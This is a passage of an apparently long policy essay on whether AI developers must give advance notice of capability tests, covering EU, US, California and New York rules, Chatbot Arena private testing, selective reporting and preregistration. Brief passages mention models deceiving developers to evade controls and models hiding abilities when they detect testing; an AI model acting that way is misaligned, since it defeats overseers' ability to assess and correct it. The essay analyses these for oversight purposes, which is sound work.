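A more serious problem is that an AI developer can run tests without any sign visible to outsiders. The NRC, by contrast, knows where every American power reactor is and stations its own inspectors at the operating plants. A company can't build a reactor without anyone noticing, and it would struggle to hide a major test from an inspector who works on the site.

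Nuclear power may not be the best comparison for the harm AI could cause. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, looked for lessons in several dangerous industries, including reactor research and experimental aircraft. They focused mainly on biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, because these seemed most like AI in how fast, widely and irreversibly harm can spread. That is a sensible reason to look beyond reactors when deciding which AI activities need oversight, but it matters less for questions such as how long inspectors need to read a test procedure.

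A sixty-day notice period is short compared with the time it takes to build a power plant, but it is a problem for AI tests, which may take only a few days.

The disagreement about risk would make 10 CFR 50.59 hard to copy for AI. An American nuclear operator can judge whether a test would more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident because its safety analysis report already describes the possible accidents and the protections against them. AI has no agreed baseline of this kind, so a regulator would have to set one before it could let developers screen their own tests for added risk.

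## What must AI developers announce today?

The European Union's AI Act, US federal law and California's law on advanced models all allow a developer to run a capability evaluation on its own computers without announcing it first. Duties under AI laws depend on how much computing went into a model, whether it is on the market and whether it has hurt anyone, so a developer may have to tell the authorities about a large training run, a release or an accident. The American nuclear regulator, by contrast, works from a list of tests that each new plant must pass.

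### Europe's rule for trials on real people

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market or into service. The exemption covers a developer that tests an unreleased model for hacking ability in its own data centre. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

Article 60 governs many of those real-world tests. It applies to systems that the Act treats as high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring, education or policing. A company that wants to try its software for ranking job applicants at a real employer before selling it must send a testing plan to the national authority that oversees the market for such products. The trial can't start until the authority approves it. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the trial counts as approved, unless national law requires explicit approval.

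The company must also register the trial in an EU database, with a summary of the plan, and it normally needs the applicants' informed consent. The trial can last up to six months, and the company can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. Inspectors may visit unannounced, and the company must report the final outcome.

This is prior approval with a time limit for the regulator, so officials usually can't block a trial by ignoring it. It would be a reasonable template for risky AI tests, but it doesn't cover the ones discussed here. The Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. Google's hacking challenges used simulated targets, and hacking is not Gemini's intended purpose. Even the 2026 tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems would probably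 have fallen outside Article 60, because the testers thought they were running a simulation.

The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 60 is in a separate chapter of the Act, which was due to apply from August 2026. The duties for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, began in August 2025.

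### Two weeks to report a very large model

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, developers of the largest general-purpose models must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, about them. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer has two weeks to give notice after the model meets that condition, or after learning that it will.

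The second part of that deadline can make the notice due quite early. According to the Act's preamble, companies can know the total before training ends because they book computing power long before they use it. A developer that commits in January to a run that will cross the threshold in March should notify the Commission in January or early February, when many of the important tests would still be months away.

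The notice has to show that the model meets the condition, which mostly means counting operations. It doesn't have to list the tests the developer plans to run. Article 55 separately requires the developer to evaluate the model, document its attempts to make the model misbehave, and report serious incidents. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask for the documents and run its own evaluations. An official could use the Article 52 notice as a reason to ask about testing, but the developer doesn't have to give a test date unprompted.

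The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to a notice rule. The Code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories must write a framework describing how they will assess and limit severe risks. The framework must set out "trigger points" for lighter tests during a model's life. For instance, a company might promise to run automated biology tests every three months, or each time the computing used in training doubles. The framework must also define the capability levels at which the company would consider the risk unacceptable.

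Signatories finish the framework within four weeks of their Article 52 notice and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. The Office can then know roughly when a developer will test, and which results would worry the developer, before many of the tests happen. This resembles the early certification plan in aviation, but without the detailed test plans that the FAA approves later. A standing schedule like this is much more practical for continuous testing than a separate notice for each run.

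The Code's other main document, the Model Report, is due later. The developer must give it to the AI Office by the time it releases the model, or up to 15 business days afterwards if it has sent an interim version and is acting in good faith. The report covers the evaluations and their results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random samples help prevent the developer from picking only the most reassuring ones, but they don't help if it leaves out a whole evaluation, because the Office may not know the evaluation exists.

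A company that doesn't sign the Code still has to comply with the Act, but may do so in another way. Meta, for example, declined to sign when the Code came out.

### Washington's quarterly notices, and what replaced them

The United States came close to requiring advance notice of training. In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect companies' notices of ongoing and planned training, their safety test results, and details of their protections against theft. For most models, the order applied above 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold.

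In September 2024, the department proposed a detailed version. It would have required companies to report every quarter whether they were training such a model or building or buying a very large computing cluster, or planned to do so within six months. First-quarter notices would have been due by 15 April, so a company planning to start training in May would have had to report it by then. The department would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The fixed dates would also have given companies little choice about when to file.

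The order required advance notice of training and computing clusters, but for safety tests it required companies to report only the results. A company could have run a biology test twenty times before the department asked about it. But officials would have known that a large model was coming and could have asked what the company planned to measure.

The department never finalised the rule. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The new administration had no general replacement until 2 June 2026, when Trump signed an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. He had withdrawn an earlier version amid concerns that it would make American companies less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration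 with AI Developers*.

The June order set up a voluntary system that gives the government access to certain advanced models up to 30 days before wider release, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order's provision for classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency. Stanciuc reports that the order led to the voluntary framework for hacking tests that the White House finalised in August.

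If the benchmarks stay secret, developers can't practise on them first and then volunteer for the official test only once they expect a good score. But the arrangement starts near the end of development, when the developer may already have been testing the model for months, and the government doesn't learn about those earlier tests through the arrangement.

The window is also counted back from the release date, so a company that keeps a model for its own researchers has no date to count from, however capable the model is. The May 2026 agreements between the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and three developers also focus on evaluation before release.

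In September 2026, the administration added the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. The text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

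The monitoring starts during training, before the stage the June order covers. But the reports go to the company's own directors, and the government gets no notice. According to the Accord, it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the Accord as a one-page document and notes that a new federal group, the Super Intelligence Force, is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be around the start of February 2027.

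### California's reports on internal use

Because federal law requires little, the states have written the binding rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law defines a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

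SB 53 also covers models that the public never sees. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. This is the closest American law comes to requiring regular reports on in-house evaluations, but the office receives only a summary, after the assessment is done. An official who reads in April that a developer found the risk from its internal model low won't necessarily learn how many tests the company ran in January, or which ones it decided not to rely on.

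The duty to follow the published framework could let California enforce advance notice that the law doesn't require. If a developer promised in its framework to tell the state before each major round of testing, breaking that promise would violate the law, with penalties of up to $1 million. A careful company lawyer would therefore advise against making the promise.

Companies will put less into a document if the state can fine them for not following it, and there is some sign of this already. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" for SB 53, alongside its main safety policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the compliance version as weaker and said that it has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

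SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, covering incidents such as loss of control of a model that causes injury or death, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. Anthropic's accidental break-ins during testing probably wouldn't qualify on either ground, since nobody reported an injury or catastrophic damage.

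The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exception is sensible, because developers would have a reason to run fewer deception tests if they had to file an incident report each time a test elicited deception. But the exception depends partly on what the developer meant the test to do, and a dated test plan would be better evidence of that than the developer's word afterward.

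New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that Anthropic backed both laws and a third transparency bill, SB 315 in Illinois. Transparency laws of this type require developers to explain how they manage risk and to report when something goes wrong, but do not regulate the timing of their tests.

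Congress could also override the state rules. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan draft from June 2026 would have created a federal framework and temporarily blocked certain state AI laws. Later that year, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. thezvi described it as a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act, and thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing because it would have displaced so much state law. Losing California's quarterly summaries would matter to anyone interested in tests of unreleased models, because no federal rule serves the same purpose.

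### Notice before training and internal use

Most proposals for stronger rules would require developers to report earlier in a model's life. A government could require them to share information before a large training run, as the Commerce Department planned to. It could keep a registry that lists each model from the start of training. Or it could require developers to describe a model's abilities and risks in a system card before their own staff start using the model, instead of when customers do.

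An official would learn from each of these that a model exists and that somebody should be testing it. Later test reports could also be linked to a registry entry, so officials could notice when a registered model had no biology results. But none of these would reveal that a developer had run the biology test and got a result it disliked.

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's accompanying proposed framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish system cards for high-risk models and a risk report at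 least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire at least one independent evaluator.

According to The Decoder, Amodei cited the FAA as his example because AI models, like aircraft, should pass technical inspections before release. The FAA also requires test plans and reports on earlier flights. A rule that copied only the inspection would still let developers run practice tests without disclosing them.

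OpenAI made a similar request in September. It asked Congress for testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for federal legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out in some detail:

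- Developers would assess a model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as at release, and would disclose serious incidents publicly.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit models. The authorities could block a release, or internal training and use, if the risk to society was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access close to an employee's.
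- After a large jump in capability, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.
- The authorities could halt the training or deployment of a model whose safety and security fell short of the standard for its level of capability.

The first principle matters most for notice because it would produce a document at two points where most American law now requires none. Whether that document would work as a notice depends on who receives it and when. A risk assessment that stays in the company's files until an auditor requests it gives no one advance notice. If the company had to send it to an agency before training, the agency would learn about the model perhaps months before release, and the assessment could easily include a list of planned tests.

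The waiting period raises a harder problem because it depends on test results. Someone has to decide whether a model is much more capable than the last one, and the developer will usually have the first results. A developer that wants to use its new model immediately would benefit from a modest score, which it could easily get by making little effort to elicit the model's capabilities. Notice of the tests would help a regulator check that the developer had made a proper effort. The regulator would also need to know the day training ended to tell when the waiting period began.

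Anthropic has voluntarily started a shorter version. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model in research to make future models more capable, but it may use it for safety and security work. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. WPXI reported that the delay would let Anthropic improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developer intends), and that no particular incident prompted it.

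By announcing the delay, Anthropic gave the public more than a month's notice of a major training run, the sort of information that would have gone to the Commerce Department under Biden's order. Anthropic could have kept quiet. In the announcement, it didn't say which tests the new model will face, and Amodei said the company would delay further if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

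### OpenAI's answer, and the critics'

Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own. They argued for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", as The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes the proposed limits as flexible. Such limits need capability evaluations even more than Amodei's waiting period does, because nobody can enforce a ceiling on a model's ability without measuring it. A company would also stand to lose a lot by reporting a high score, so a regulator enforcing the limits would be unwise to rely on results from tests it heard about only afterwards.

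thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed the call for risk assessments and independent audits but doubted that they would bind anyone. Who audits the reports, and who decides what must go in them? He couldn't see how to specify a report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game if they chose to, and he thought the same of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He pointed to Anthropic's separate framework for SB 53 as evidence that companies will write one document for the law and another for real use. On mandatory testing, he observed that the major developers already test before release, so a bare requirement to test would change little.

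These objections apply to advance notice too. A notice that gives only a subject and a date would be as easy to game as a vague risk report. Even if it names the model version and the pass mark, somebody has to compare it with the results, and the developer can still leave tests it never announced out of those results.

*Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports two objections from Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He said that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could shut it down, and that rules for companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and keep rivals out. The first objection is much weaker against a notice requirement than against a power to block models, since an official can't stop anything with a notice. The second depends on how much developers must file. A two-page filing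 wouldn't burden a start-up much, but a full protocol for every evaluation might, unless the rule exempted smaller developers.

Congress has passed none of this. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that legislation has largely stalled, though Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and their leaders have joined calls for a bill. It adds that the White House may respond coolly. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic. The three bills Amodei endorsed by name would tighten export controls on chips and related technology, so they would not affect how developers test their models.

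The table sets out the main duties and proposals, with the internal capability evaluation in the last row.

| Trigger | Recipient | Timing | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world trial of a high-risk system (AI Act, Article 60) | National authority and EU database | Approval before the trial; 30 days' silence usually counts as approval | Binding |
| Training passes 10²⁵ operations (AI Act, Article 52) | European Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it | Binding |
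| Developer confirms its safety framework, with trigger points for tests (EU Code) | AI Office | Within five business days | Voluntary |
| Release (EU Code's Model Report) | AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later | Voluntary |
| Large training run planned within six months (Commerce Department proposal, 2024) | Commerce Department | Quarterly | Never in force |
| Release (June 2026 order) | Federal agencies | Access up to 30 days before | Voluntary |
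| Release (California, SB 53) | Public | By release | Binding |
| Assessment of risk from internal use (California, SB 53) | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Binding |
| Critical safety incident (California, SB 53) | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days; 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are at imminent risk | Binding |
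| Safety incident (New York, RAISE Act) | State regulator | Within 72 hours | Binding from January 2027 |
| Start of training or internal use (Amodei's first principle) | Not settled | Risk assessment at the start | Proposal |
| Capability evaluation on the developer's own computers | Nobody | None | No duty to give notice under the EU, federal or California rules above |

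## Would notice stop developers from choosing which results to report?

A developer doesn't have to announce its internal tests, so it can run the same test as often as it likes and publish only one result.

Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it scores above a threshold. Scores vary from run to run, partly because there is some randomness in a model's answers. If each run independently has a chance q of scoring below the threshold, the chance that at least one of n runs does so is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

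If a model stays below the threshold in only one run out of five (q = 0.2), a developer that runs the test once has a 20% chance of a reassuring result. If the developer runs the test ten times and publishes only the lowest score, the chance rises to about 89%.

| Chance that one run looks safe | Best of 4 runs | Best of 10 runs | Best of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59% | 89% | 99% |
| 5% | 19% | 40% | 64% |
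| 1% | 4% | 10% | 18% |

Choosing which run to report helps a developer most when the model is near the threshold. Anthropic's virology score of 0.81, for example, was just above the threshold of 0.80, and a second run could reverse that result. A model that easily exceeds the threshold every time will still look dangerous even if the developer can choose from twenty runs. The formula also overstates the gain when runs aren't independent, because choosing among ten runs doesn't help if they all give the same result.

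The calculation for ordinary benchmark scores is similar. If scores follow a bell curve, the best run will beat the true score by an average of 0.56 standard deviations when there are two runs, 1.54 when there are ten and 2.25 when there are fifty. The standard deviation measures how much scores vary. For a model with a true score of 70 and a standard deviation of 2, published scores would average about 73 if the developer always reported the best of ten runs, and about 67 if it always reported the worst.

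A developer wants a high score on a benchmark that customers look at, but a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities, because a low score there lets it avoid adding safeguards or delaying a release.

A low score is also easier to get, because weak elicitation will produce one. If the developer takes away the model's tools and gives it little time, the chance of a reassuring result in one run might rise from 20% to 90%. Weakening the test this way works as well as reporting the most reassuring of ten normal runs, but it leaves no discarded results and looks much like an honest mistake.

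### Twenty-seven private models

The best evidence of large-scale private testing comes from Chatbot Arena, a benchmark website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. Developers want a high rank, which gets attention from the press and the industry.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers were testing several unreleased versions of a model at once, without having to publish all the scores. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Meta tested its 27 just before it released Llama 4, and had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that handle images. The researchers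 found no private versions from academic laboratories.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" was written without access to the private scores, so it doesn't establish how much Meta gained. It uses a simulation to estimate the possible gain, but reports two inconsistent figures: about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another.

The researchers also ran a small experiment on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of one model under different names, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to take the operator's reply seriously.

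That reply is LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the amount of variation in their simulation arbitrarily. This is a good objection, because the gain from picking the best score is proportional to that variation. LMArena also denies favouring big companies. It says that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024.

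LMArena's answer to the experiment with identical copies is weaker. LMArena correctly points out that the two scores have overlapping margins of error, so the difference could be due to chance. But a developer that can hide the lower score benefits even if the difference is due to chance.

LMArena's best argument is that the site keeps collecting votes, so a model that got a lucky score in private testing will move back towards its true level. LMArena estimates that picking the best of 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage shrinks to nothing as more votes arrive. More votes won't remove the advantage of releasing the version that visitors actually prefer, but LMArena considers finding that version part of the site's purpose.

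Tests for dangerous capabilities rarely have anything like these new votes to correct a lucky score. A developer runs the test, publishes the score in a system card and moves on to the next model.

Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena did neither. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (updated on 30 April 2026), still let developers test several private versions, withdraw them and receive the results privately. If a developer later releases one of these versions, its score stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Once a public model's test has begun, the site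 won't stop it and will publish the score.

### What model reports leave out

Singh and colleagues could count Meta's private versions because they appeared on a public website, but outsiders can't count the tests for dangerous capabilities that a developer runs on its own computers. Readers have to rely on the system card. Carro, Burnell and colleagues found in *PREP-Eval* that recent cards from the largest developers gave very little information about whether the model had taken other, unreported tests. Most cards also gave little reason for choosing a benchmark beyond its popularity.

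In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) present a checklist for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, which they drew up after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The checklist covers whether a report identifies the exact version of the model, describes how the developer elicited its abilities and gives the number of runs. It also covers whether the report gives "falsification" conditions, meaning results that would have changed the developer's conclusions, such as a score above the average virologist's, and whether the developer preregistered them.

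*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed then available. None of the three gave concrete falsification conditions, a sample question or a full account of elicitation. Between them, the reports partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but no single report came close to that total on any one test. All three appeared before the checklist, so later reports may well be better.

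A missing detail doesn't prove that a developer was hiding something, but Reed and colleagues show how much a reader's impression can depend on the choice of test. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in which each question had one correct answer to pick. The model scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

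OpenAI disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio published the harder format only afterwards, so there is no sign that OpenAI picked the easier one to hide the improvement. But a developer with access to both formats could run both and report only the result that shows no progress. If it had committed to the harder format in a dated plan, readers would notice the switch.

Google's Gemini report compared the model's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini scored higher on three of the six tests and roughly the same on the other three, though the humans had taken a harder version of one of the six. A plan that named the human comparison in advance would have made its absence from the report obvious.

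### Heart trials before and after registration

Medical researchers face the same temptation, and they have been registering their plans for much longer. The United States opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Before they have the results, researchers use it to record which outcome they will treat as the main one.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, studied 55 large trials of ways to treat or prevent heart disease, all with funding from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, which had registered their main outcome in advance, only 2 (8%) did.

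Registration could have caused this drop by preventing researchers from choosing their main result after seeing the data. A heart trial measures many things, such as blood pressure, heart attacks, strokes and deaths. If a treatment does nothing, and each of ten independent measures has a 5% chance of looking significant anyway, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. Before registration, researchers could report that one as the main result. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on a measure related to heart disease other than their main one. Without registration, some of these trials might have been published as successes.

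But other things changed too. By the 2000s, patients in the comparison groups were getting better standard care, which left less room for new treatments to improve on it. Earlier researchers may also have found the easiest improvements already. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out two other explanations, since the share of trials that used a placebo hadn't changed and industry funding made no difference to the results. But they couldn't separate the effect of registration from everything else that happened around 2000. Registration probably explains part of the 49-percentage-point drop, but we shouldn't assume it explains all of it.

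Registering clinical trials didn't stop researchers from changing which outcomes they reported. In the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues took 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 and compared each paper with the trial's registered plan or protocol. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added about five outcomes per trial without declaring them as new.

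Goldacre's team sent the journals correction letters about 58 of the 67 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Some editors disputed the team's method. There can be a good reason for changing an outcome, but the papers should have given it, and the journals' reviewers should have asked for it. A dated plan is useful only if somebody compares it with the results, and even the leading journals often failed to do so.

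One reason to expect less from registration in AI is that a developer can commit to a main outcome in advance and still rerun the test until the result looks good. A large heart trial, like a test flight, costs too much to repeat in this way, so researchers who have committed to a main outcome have little left to choose.

Heart researchers also usually hope to find an effect, whereas a developer running a danger test hopes to find nothing. Side-effect reporting is a closer comparison. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying heart data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. If registration worked on danger tests, published results should get worse, because developers would no longer leave out the unwelcome ones.

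### Committing before the model exists

Preregistration also works best when nobody can look at the data before filing the plan. Medical researchers file theirs before treating the patients, but an AI model is often already available, so a tester can try twenty prompts and then preregister the best one.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way around this for scientists who use language models as measuring instruments, for example to sort thousands of documents into categories. These scientists can change the prompt or settings until the model gives the answer they want, which is a form of p-hacking (trying one analysis after another until a result looks significant). Under the proposal, a scientist files a full plan that lists which future models would qualify, and then has to use the first qualifying model released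 after the filing.

To test the idea, the researchers chose two questions with known answers. The first was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The researchers took the true answer to be none, since good chatbots weren't yet widely available. The second was how many of 100 pairs of food diary entries from consecutive days showed fewer calories on the second day. The true answer was about half.

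The researchers put the questions to 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, using 11 configurations. Some changed the wording of the prompt, for example by hinting at the desired answer. Others changed the randomness of the model's answers or gave it ten items at once. The researchers counted a configuration as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day as lower in calories at least 53% of the time.

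On the peer reviews, 23 combinations of model and configuration produced a false result, and 17 of these configurations failed to do so on the next model. On the food diaries, 32 of 44 failed to do so. The proposal would therefore have blocked almost three-quarters of the hacks in each case.

They then followed their own advice and filed their plan on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI released the next qualifying model, Grok 4.20. Of the seven hacks that had worked on the last model released before the filing date, six failed on Grok. The sample is small, but the result matches that of the larger sample.

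A scientist who chose the most promising configuration instead of a random one would still have failed at least 60% of the time. The wait between releases is also short, with a median of about ten days.

The published results suggest why this works. On the food diaries, 44 of the 184 valid results (24%) crossed the 53% line. A configuration that had crossed it on one model crossed it again on the next about 27% of the time. Past success barely predicted future success, so most of these hacks were probably flukes that appeared because someone had tried many configurations. Past success was a somewhat better guide on the peer reviews, where 26% of hacks carried over, against a general rate of 12%. The thresholds were low, however. With 100 food diary pairs, a result would have to reach 59% to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

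A developer could adapt this for a danger test by filing its plan before it finishes training the model. It would then have to choose a prompt before seeing which ones the finished model does badly with.

But the developer has an advantage over the scientists in the experiment because it makes the model. If the first score is alarming, the developer can train the model a little more and submit the next checkpoint instead. Weak elicitation, unlike a fluke, is also likely to carry over from one model to the next. A hacking test without tools will probably understate any model's ability, whether or not the model existed when the developer wrote the plan.

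### A protocol for AI tests

Carro and colleagues have written the most complete protocol for preregistering AI evaluations. It has six phases. In the first three, the tester sets out the purpose of the evaluation, chooses the methods and analysis, and writes a project plan. The tester then files a dated copy of the plan, either publicly or only with trusted outsiders, before collecting the data, analyzing it and drawing conclusions. Finally, the tester files a report that explains every departure from the plan.

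Testers can therefore change their plans. If half the tasks turn out to be broken, testers can fix them and explain the change. This answers much of the Frontier Model Forum's worry that a fixed plan makes flaws harder to correct. Carro and colleagues also suggest that developers who test continuously could say in advance which tests they will use to check progress and which they will save for the final model. That would help with the real-time dashboards, since a developer wouldn't need to file anything for its daily measurements.

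A developer could run the test first and file the plan afterwards. Carro and colleagues think public filing discourages this, because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan that a tester who has already finished can't easily make. That may deter developers when tests are expensive, but a developer with a quick test could make the changes and rerun it overnight.

Carro and colleagues recommend the protocol mainly for results that will serve as evidence, as in an audit or an important decision. They think it is less suited to exploratory work, very short deadlines and established routine tests. They designed it to be accessible to small and medium-sized teams and doubt that it covers everything a big laboratory has to do for a frontier model. They demonstrate it on five existing studies and one hypothetical case. This shows that someone can fill in the forms, but not that doing so makes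 reporting more honest.

Few AI researchers are used to preregistering their work. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, note that the main AI publishing venues don't require it. Surveys they cite from other fields suggest that researchers find preregistration stressful and slow but recommend it anyway.

### What a clean result is worth

Even a fully honest record can contain a worthless test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out how much anyone should learn when testers try and fail to make a model misbehave.

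The answer depends partly on how rare the bad behaviour is. Suppose testers try 520 prompts, the size of one popular test set, and see nothing harmful. If the model misbehaves once in every 100 prompts, a clean result would happen only about 0.5% of the time, so it is good evidence against a rate that high. At a rate of once in every 1,000 prompts, a clean result would happen 59% of the time, and testers would need almost 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%.

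The strength of a clean result as evidence also depends on how well the test can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. In one of Kaur's examples, testers get harmful behaviour out of a dangerous model 90% of the time and out of an acceptable one 10% of the time. The acceptable model is then nine times as likely to produce a clean result, so a clean result is strong evidence that a model is acceptable.

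If the developer repeats the whole exercise ten times and publishes one clean result, the dangerous model has a 65% chance of producing at least one, and the acceptable model is almost certain to. The acceptable model is therefore only about one and a half times as likely as the dangerous one to yield a published clean result. If the developer commits in advance to a single attempt and keeps to it, the ratio is nine to one again.

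Weak elicitation does as much damage as selective reporting, and committing to a test in advance doesn't prevent it. Suppose the testers are so unskilled that they get harmful behaviour out of a dangerous model only 15% of the time, compared with 10% for an acceptable one. The dangerous model then has an 85% chance of a clean result, and the acceptable one has a 90% chance. Even if the developer preregistered this test, ran it once and reported it faithfully, readers would learn almost nothing about whether the model was dangerous.

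Kaur recommends that testers try the same method on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability, and publish how often the method brings it out. If it works only 15% of the time, readers will know to ignore a failure to find the ability in the new model. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish this figure. The check is less reliable if the new model can tell when it is being tested and the reference model cannot, since the new model might hide an ability that the reference model shows.

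The unit of counting also needs to be set in advance. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model. Of 328 prompts, 4 (1.2%) led to a response judged worse than a standard refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response is the one that matters to them, and nobody can calculate it from the report. Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose the more flattering count, but a developer with both numbers could report only the one that made its model look better.

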